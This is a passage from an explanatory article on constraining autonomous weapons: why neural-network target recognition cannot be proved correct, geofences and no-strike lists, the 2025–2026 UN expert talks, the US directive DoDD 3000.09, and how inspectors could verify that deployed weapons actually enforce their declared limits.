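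The term "combatant" has the same problem. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is protected even in full uniform, and a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. Outlook India notes that a person's status can change between the weapon's activation and the strike.

Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature, so a designer can replace the legal term with a target type and leave the remaining judgement to the person who launches the weapon. But the software must still recognise that type in an image. A geofence program compares a position with a boundary, and its correct output can be defined exactly in a few lines of mathematics. There is no comparable definition of which images show a tank, across every angle and lighting condition and when trees hide half of it. Developers instead train a neural network on thousands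 of labelled pictures, which provide the right answers for those pictures but don't define the right answer for a new one.

### What neural-network verification proves

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks. For an image classifier, the usual one is stability around a given picture x:

```
IF    no pixel of picture y differs from picture x by more than ε
THEN  the network gives y the same label as x
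```

A toy network takes as input the brightness of two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It calculates the score max(0, 3a − 2b) − 0.5 and outputs "tank" if the score is positive. For a picture with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the score is 1.1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the worst case is a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, where the score is still 0.6. The output is therefore "tank" for every picture in that range, and there are infinitely many of them if brightness can take any value.

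A larger network contains many steps like max(0, …), each with two cases. With 300 of them there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a verifier calculates bounds that rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of this size, each with about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. By 2025, the test problems in the field's annual competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of the problems involving it allowed only a few pixels to change.

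Theorems about the smaller networks are more useful because those networks take inputs such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. An engineer can therefore state what the network must never advise when an aircraft is close and straight ahead. An image classifier's inputs are brightness values. The property a commander cares about is hard to state in those terms, so engineers prove stability as a substitute.

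The substitute falls short of correct recognition in two ways. First, a wrong answer can be stable. If the two-pixel picture shows a school bus, the same calculation proves that the network will call every slightly altered version a tank too. Second, the proof covers only small changes. Test problems often allow one or two brightness steps out of 255, while shifting the camera by a single pixel can change the values along every edge in the picture by far more. The proof also does not cover a change as large as added plastic sheeting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

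### Choosing an area that needs less recognition

If target recognition can't be proved correct, the user can choose an area where errors matter less. Suppose a network labels 95 per cent of armoured vehicles correctly and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. The table shows what it would select in two areas.

| Area | Armoured vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share that are wrong |
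|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch of the front | 20 | 10 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Town | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |

The software is the same in both rows, so a user can learn little about a strike from the software's accuracy in trials without also knowing what is in the area. A fence around the right area can protect civilians more than a better network can.

The safest version is a place and time in which nobody expects any civilians at all, such as open sea or an evacuated strip along the front. People move, however, so this assumption needs a margin of its own:

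```
IF    nobody was inside the area or within 5 km of it at the last look
AND   nobody travels faster than 15 m/s
THEN  nobody is inside the area for the next 333 seconds
```

This theorem is as sound as those about the vehicle's own margin, and it gives a time limit that the weapon's clock can enforce. If everyone moves on foot at 1.5 m/s, the limit is about 56 minutes. The theorem's first line is hard to verify, because a reconnaissance drone can see that a road is empty but not whether a family is in a cellar.

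A user who has not observed the area recently relies on an estimate of how likely civilians are to enter it. If a civilian enters once every 50 hours on average, the chance that one enters during a half-hour mission is about 1 per cent. Over 1,000 such missions, that happens about ten times. If the weapon searches for five hours, the chance rises to almost 10 per cent per mission.

Old information also makes this approach less reliable. A map may still mark a village as evacuated after its residents have returned to repair their houses or harvest their fields.

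### Lists of protected sites and signs

Another method is to name what the weapon must not strike. The Australian researcher Jason Scholz and colleagues propose "minimally-just" weapons, which would use AI only to avert attacks on protected sites, protected symbols such as the red cross, and people who signal surrender. Such a weapon wouldn't have to judge whether a strike is lawful, which is what more ambitious proposals for ethical robots require. The exclusions can be added to the fence:

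```
permit_release = inside and not listed_site
                 and not protected_sign
```

It is easy to prove that this version permits a release only when the plain fence would also permit it, because the extra conditions can only withhold permission. This holds however badly the software recognises signs. If recognition is poor, the software may refuse releases needlessly or fail to block strikes that the plain fence would also have permitted.

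The theorem covers each release separately, not the mission as a whole. A weapon that is prevented from striking an ambulance may keep searching and strike a civilian lorry, which it would not have reached if it had used its warhead on the ambulance. Users may also launch weapons into more dangerous places because they trust the exclusions.

Sites on a no-strike list are ordinary keep-out zones, so all the proofs about geometry and rounding apply to them. A list can fail because it is incomplete or because nobody loads it. In October 2015, a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US no-strike list, but the US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without the list. An onboard fence that kept the weapons disarmed until it held a current list might have prevented the attack.

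Recognising a sign from the air does not require a map, but it may happen very late. In a camera image 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a red cross 2 metres wide spans about four pixels at a distance of 500 metres. At 100 metres it spans about 22 and is much easier to recognise, but a weapon diving at 40 m/s is then 2.5 seconds from impact. The weapon needs a way to abort within that time and somewhere to divert to.

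| Test | Area with no civilians expected | List of protected sites | Recognition of protected signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians move | Fails when someone enters, though a short time limit helps | Protects them only at listed sites | Protects them only near a sign |
| The map is old | Fails if people have returned | Fails for new or relocated sites | Not affected |
| The enemy misuses signs | Not affected | Not affected if someone checks each entry | Shields the enemy's vehicles |

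Misusing the red cross is illegal, but an army that has lost many vehicles to autonomous weapons has a strong motive to paint crosses on the rest. Each false cross protects a military vehicle and gives the other side a reason to switch off its weapons' check for crosses, which would leave real ambulances unprotected too. A designer could require a human decision to override a sign, but a weapon without a radio link can't receive one.

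None of these exclusions would have helped much in Zaporizhzhia. Petrol stations and apartment buildings are ordinary civilian objects with no protective emblem, and a list of all of them would amount to a keep-out zone over the city.

### Whether limits on area are enough

Supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with the alternatives. Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI, since a bomb or an ordinary artillery shell falls without any check on what it will hit. This argument is strong on the stretch of front in the table, where a barrage that struck vehicles at random would hit a civilian vehicle one time in three, compared with about one time in 190 for the autonomous weapon.

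The comparison is less favourable in the town. Few commanders could justify shelling 1,000 civilian vehicles to destroy two tanks, so the realistic alternative may be no attack. A weapon that appears precise makes the attack look acceptable, although five in six of its selections would be wrong. Tight limits on area, time and target type answer this objection only if users keep to them, and a user can send the same drone to a town instead of an empty field just by entering new coordinates.

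The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the others. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports this as its position in November 2026, after states had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

A geofence is a better safeguard for weapons that target objects than for weapons that target people. If an area contains only tanks and empty desert, keeping the weapon inside it is most of what is needed to avoid unlawful targets. But if the area contains enemy soldiers, some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a boundary can't separate them from the rest. A weapon that targets people can therefore make unlawful strikes even where there are no civilians.

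A supporter can answer that a shell cannot accept a surrender either, but a person decides to fire the shell at most a few minutes before it lands, while a loitering weapon may select someone an hour after launch. A time limit of a few minutes would remove much of this difference, though it would not satisfy those who object to a machine choosing human targets at all. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, call the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" in The Straits Times' *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle that disagreement, because the objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

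A ban on targeting people would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone if it was aiming at a propane tank. Restrictions on weapons that don't target people could have covered it, for example by allowing only targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to go further and prohibit all weapons that can take lives without human involvement. His ban would cover the drone, but it would also cover a ten-minute strike on military tanks in an empty desert, because the strike could kill their crews.

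## Rules that call for geographic limits, and how compliance could be checked

Whoever launches an autonomous weapon chooses its geofence, and can choose a bad one or none. An international rule or a military's own internal rule could limit that choice. The international rule is only a draft, but the United States has an internal rule in force. Neither lets outsiders check whether a deployed weapon has the geofence it is supposed to have.

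### The UN experts' draft

The most detailed international wording is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025 from the group of governmental experts that also worked on a definition of these weapons. It sets out how states "should" keep human judgement and control over them. Four of its measures concern fences and fail-safes:

- Limit the scale of an operation, which includes the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
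- Make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation, or do both.
- Confine the weapon's operation to a defined perimeter, and use it only against military objects.

A stored boundary is a mission parameter, so the measure on parameters would stop a learning system from redrawing its own fence.

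An engineer would have to make several choices before turning this wording into a specification. "Operation" could mean flight or the use of force, so the perimeter could limit where the weapon moves or where it releases force. A missile that crosses 30 kilometres of farmland to reach a two-kilometre box would comply only under the second reading. The deactivation measure offers alternatives, so a radio command alone would meet it, although jamming would block the command. The draft gives no failure rate for self-destruction.

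States have agreed on such rates before, under the same convention. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines requires that, of the activated antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days and no more than one in a thousand still work as a mine after 120 days. The M85 bomblet's self-destruct device would have exceeded the 10 per cent limit in Norway's firing test, where it failed in about a quarter of the few cases when it was needed.

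The draft does not require the limits to be built into the weapons. A commander can limit the weapons' geographical scope by ordering a unit to use them only east of a river, even if they have no geofence.

### What survived in September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

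The loss of "design and development" matters most for a geofence, because a rule about use alone falls on the commander, who can comply by issuing a written order, and doesn't require a manufacturer to build anything. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters the day before, because some delegations rejected the word "shall" and a weaker word might have diluted existing duties.

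The measure on mission parameters seems to have been dropped in the last hours. It was still in the text on the final evening, as paragraph 36D. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, Türkiye said for the record that it did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised. A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference, France named limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the adopted report. The automatic transcript of that meeting is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

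The evidence is mixed on whether the adopted report kept the limits on area and duration. They had been in the draft since at least February 2025, when the campaign group Article 36 (2025) counted them among the core elements of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch doesn't list them among the cuts, and it would probably have noticed their removal. But Panama complained at the September meeting that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, which the list of measures was meant to provide. The exact wording is in the adopted report, which is not binding and which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

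### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and may recommend making it a binding protocol.

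The table gives the main positions. The states' positions come mostly from the September transcripts, but the November opposition of the United States, Russia and Israel is from Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The Red Cross's additions are from its working paper, ICRC (2026), and the campaigners' demand is from Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

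| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil and five others | Start negotiating binding rules now |
| France | Negotiations are possible, but any mandate has to win consensus |
| China | A mandate that everyone can accept |
| India | More deliberation, and no stigma for the technology |
| United States | Several more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges of practice; no commitment to binding rules |
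| Russia | No new restrictions; each state decides how to exercise human control |
| Türkiye | No binding instrument, and no duty to share source code |
| Red Cross | Binding rules that keep the existing elements, ban weapons that target people and allow only targets that are military by nature |
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots | A one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol |

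Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and Anews reports that 163 called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (AP, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark as saying that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

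Even a strong treaty in 2028 would leave most of the engineering questions open, unless the experts use the two years to settle them. The subgroups on technical issues that the United States has proposed could do this, or they could take up the time without settling the questions.

### The American directive

The United States has had its own rule since 2012. The January 2023 version of DoDD 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to make a weapon complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do that, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon without a radio link can't get that input, so the directive then amounts to a release limit with an abort as its fail-safe.

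This requirement is closer to a specification than anything in the UN draft. It applies to design as well as use, and the directive also calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and realistic testing. But the area is whatever the commander intends, so a commander who enlarges it to include a town has not broken the requirement, though the laws of war still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the directive's senior-level review of a new weapon in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

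The directive therefore guards against a weapon that departs from its commander's intentions. People outside the fence may also need protection from those intentions, which requires a fence that the weapon's owner cannot easily remove.

### What "hard-coded" can mean

Some people suggest hard-coding the fence into the weapon. The boundary itself can't be permanent, because it has to change from one mission to the next. What can be permanent is the program that enforces it, together with an outer boundary that no mission may exceed:

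```
permit_release = inside_outer and inside_mission
```

A higher authority sets the outer boundary, and the commander sets a second one that can only narrow the permitted area. The program never permits release outside the outer boundary, whatever the commander enters, and the proof of this is as short as the one for the one-dimensional fence.

The outer boundary must allow for how far the front could move while a new boundary is being approved, so faster approval allows a tighter boundary. If the front advances 5 kilometres a day and approval takes two days, the existing boundary must extend at least 10 kilometres beyond the area the army needs today, and there may be villages in those 10 kilometres.

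Designers have three main ways of making the program and the outer boundary hard to change. The simplest is fixed memory, a chip whose contents the factory sets once. Neither an enemy's software nor the owner's can alter it, so correcting an error means replacing the chip. If a technician needs half an hour for each replacement, 10,000 weapons take 5,000 hours, and some of those weapons will be in trenches. Even a program proved to meet its specification may need replacing if the specification was wrong, and an outer boundary in fixed memory would be out of date within weeks.

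A designer who wants to allow changes can require a digital signature for every new program or outer boundary, as with orders from headquarters. The start-up program that checks signatures stays in fixed memory. It also needs a counter to detect and reject old versions, or someone could reload an earlier program with a valid signature and a known flaw. If the private key is lost, nobody can change the program or outer boundary without replacing chips.

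With a single key, the person who holds it can sign a version that has no fence. Splitting the power to sign among several authorities makes this harder. Suppose a weapon recognises three keys, held by the army, the defence ministry's lawyers and an independent inspectorate. If each authority is reachable within the hour nine times in ten, and each would approve an improper change one time in ten, the designer faces this choice:

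| Signatures required | Proper update goes through within the hour | Improper update goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three signatures looks like a good compromise if the authorities decide independently, and the figures are based on that assumption. If a minister can give orders to both the army and the lawyers, the second signature adds little protection. The third authority would have to be outside the government to be a real check, and few armies at war would give an outsider a veto over their weapons' software.

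All three methods protect the program only while it is in the weapon. The owner, or an enemy who captures the weapon, can replace the whole computer. Hard-coding means that removing the fence requires a technician to work on every weapon, rather than a few keystrokes. That work takes time and leaves traces that an inspector can look for.

### A lock that lasted and a fence that did not

American nuclear weapons have had a lock of this kind since the 1960s. A permissive action link is a coded switch inside the weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters a code from higher up the chain of command. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft and missiles. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Engineers put the lock deep inside the warhead, so bypassing it would require taking the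 weapon apart.

Like a good release limit, the lock blocks use by default. It stayed in weapons for decades, even though their users might have preferred to do without it, because the owner wanted it. The president holds authority over the codes, and the lock keeps subordinates from bypassing that authority but does not limit the president.

A lock may do nothing if the people in charge of it don't want it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Strategic Air Command had set the codes for similar locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that they stayed that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, the mechanism was sound but the people who controlled the codes had in effect disabled it, and no proof about the mechanism would have revealed that.

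DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, shows how quickly a manufacturer can drop a voluntary geofence. For years its software stopped drones from taking off or flying in restricted zones around places such as airports and prisons unless the pilot had obtained an unlock, although the US regulator had never required this. In January 2025 DJI replaced those zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It said the change returned control to operators, who carry the responsibility, and pointed out that US regulators now had other ways to enforce the rules, such as a signal that identifies drones in flight.

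DJI's argument is reasonable for a camera drone whose pilot the police can find. For weapons, what matters is how easily DJI removed the geofence. The geofence depended on an app and a database that DJI controlled, so an ordinary update changed the rule for a whole country's fleet without anyone having to open a drone.

A state that supplies weapons to another may be a more natural choice to control a geofence protecting foreign civilians than anyone inside the army that uses them. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave to Ukraine so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles into Russia. The United States wanted the limit because it feared escalation, and it wasn't the one using the launchers. A supplier of autonomous weapons could control their outer boundary in the same way, though the arrangement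 is likely to last only while the buyer has no other supplier.

### Why a valid proof says little about the weapon in the field

Suppose a government publishes the source code of its fence, with the specification and the proof. Anyone can rerun the proof, and it is valid. The weapons in the depot run a version that differs in one line:

```
permit_release = inside or (code_received == secret_code)
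```

The theorem is still true of the published program, but it doesn't apply to these weapons, which will fire anywhere once they receive the code.

Testing the weapon would not reveal the difference. An inspector could enter thousands of positions and get the correct answer every time, because the extra condition takes effect only when the code arrives. A code of 64 binary digits has too many possible values to try them all, just as the fence with two coordinates had too many inputs. Volkswagen hid a similar condition in about 11 million diesel cars it sold, with software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust properly only during the test.

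Several conditions must hold for a proof to apply to the weapon, and each needs its own evidence. The published source code must satisfy the specification, and the machine code must come from that source. The weapon must run that machine code, the code must control the firing circuit, and the boundary in the weapon's memory must be the one the owner declares. A proof establishes the first condition, or the first two if it extends to the machine code.

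### How an outsider could check

The December draft provided for legal reviews, voluntary exchanges of practice, and internal mechanisms to investigate incidents, but not for outside inspection. Türkiye's reservation about source code shows that even the easiest outside check would meet resistance.

An inspector can check the fence program by rerunning its proof. This requires the source code, the specification, the proof and a copy of the prover, and takes hours rather than months. A government has less reason to keep these secret than it does with target-recognition software, because the fence program contains no sensor data or target types, and a proof should hold even if the enemy has read the code. The inspector's most important task is to read the specification, which might cover the vehicle's position but not where the munition lands.

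The inspector can then reproduce the build by compiling the source code on an independent computer and checking that the result matches the program the army loads, bit for bit. The two often differ for harmless reasons, such as a date or folder name that the build tools insert into the file, so the developer has to remove these first. Once the build is reproducible, the inspector can identify the program by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that a different program matches by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷.

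Finding out what a particular weapon runs is harder. Remote attestation is one method:

1. The inspector sends the weapon a fresh random number.
2. A protected chip in the weapon reports the fingerprint of the program that it measured at start-up, and signs the fingerprint and the random number together.
3. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the reproduced build.

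The random number stops the owner from replaying an old response. But the owner may have chosen the chip's manufacturer or extracted the signing key. The owner can also leave an unaltered chip in place to respond to challenges while a second processor controls the firing circuit. Attestation is therefore convincing only if someone also opens the weapon and traces the wiring.

Inspectors can't open every weapon, but a random sample goes a long way. If a fraction f of the weapons lacks the proved fence, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is:

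```
1 − (1 − f)ⁿ
```

If one weapon in ten is affected, inspecting 29 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If one in a hundred is affected, inspectors need to check 299 for the same chance. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the stockpile.

Two conditions are hard to meet. The sample has to come from all the weapons, including any in an undeclared depot, and the weapons have to stay as the inspectors found them. Inspectors who count missile silos can expect them to be there next month, but a technician with a cable could load a different fence program ten minutes after the inspectors leave. Hard-coding helps most with this second condition. If the program is in fixed memory behind a numbered seal, removing the fence across the arsenal means breaking thousands of seals, and inspectors have a good chance of finding broken ones on a second random visit.

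### Records after an incident

The remaining way to check compliance is to investigate after something has gone wrong. In a 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states under a treaty on autonomous weapons keep records of each engagement that could later show that a human had been in control. Cryptographic protection would prevent anyone from altering the records unnoticed.

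The same idea suits a geofence. Before launch, the army makes a file containing the weapon's boundary, its time limit, the fingerprint of its fence program and a long random number. It deposits the file's fingerprint with an outside body, under the weapon's serial number, and keeps the file. The random number prevents anyone from learning about the target by testing likely boundaries against the fingerprint. If a strike later kills civilians, the army hands over the file, and the outside body checks it against the deposited fingerprint. The two won't match if the army has changed the boundary since the deposit.

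The outside body should accept only one fingerprint for each serial number. Otherwise the army could deposit two files, one with a fence around the village and one without, and open whichever suited it. Deposits also show how many weapons an army launches and when, which it may regard as a military secret. The army could reduce that problem by registering weapons in large batches, but it would then have to fix their boundaries earlier.

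A matching file shows only which boundary the army declared. The place of impact, which the army can't edit, is evidence of what the weapon did. If the crater is 3 kilometres outside the declared boundary, the fence failed, an enemy spoofed the weapon, or the weapon never had the fence in the file. If the crater is inside, whoever drew the boundary is responsible, and the owner can't blame the software for that person's decision, even if the technical cause stays unknown.

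An army can refuse to open the file, or never deposit a fingerprint. The only evidence is then what investigators find on the ground. In Zaporizhzhia they could read the code on a recovered computer module because nobody had encrypted it. A better-designed weapon would have encrypted its program and erased the keys on impact to keep the program from the enemy, which would also have destroyed the evidence of whether it had a geofence. To keep the program secret and still preserve that evidence, a treaty would have to require that some part of the weapon, such as a small sealed memory holding the boundary and the program's fingerprint, survive the impact and stay readable by anyone who finds it.
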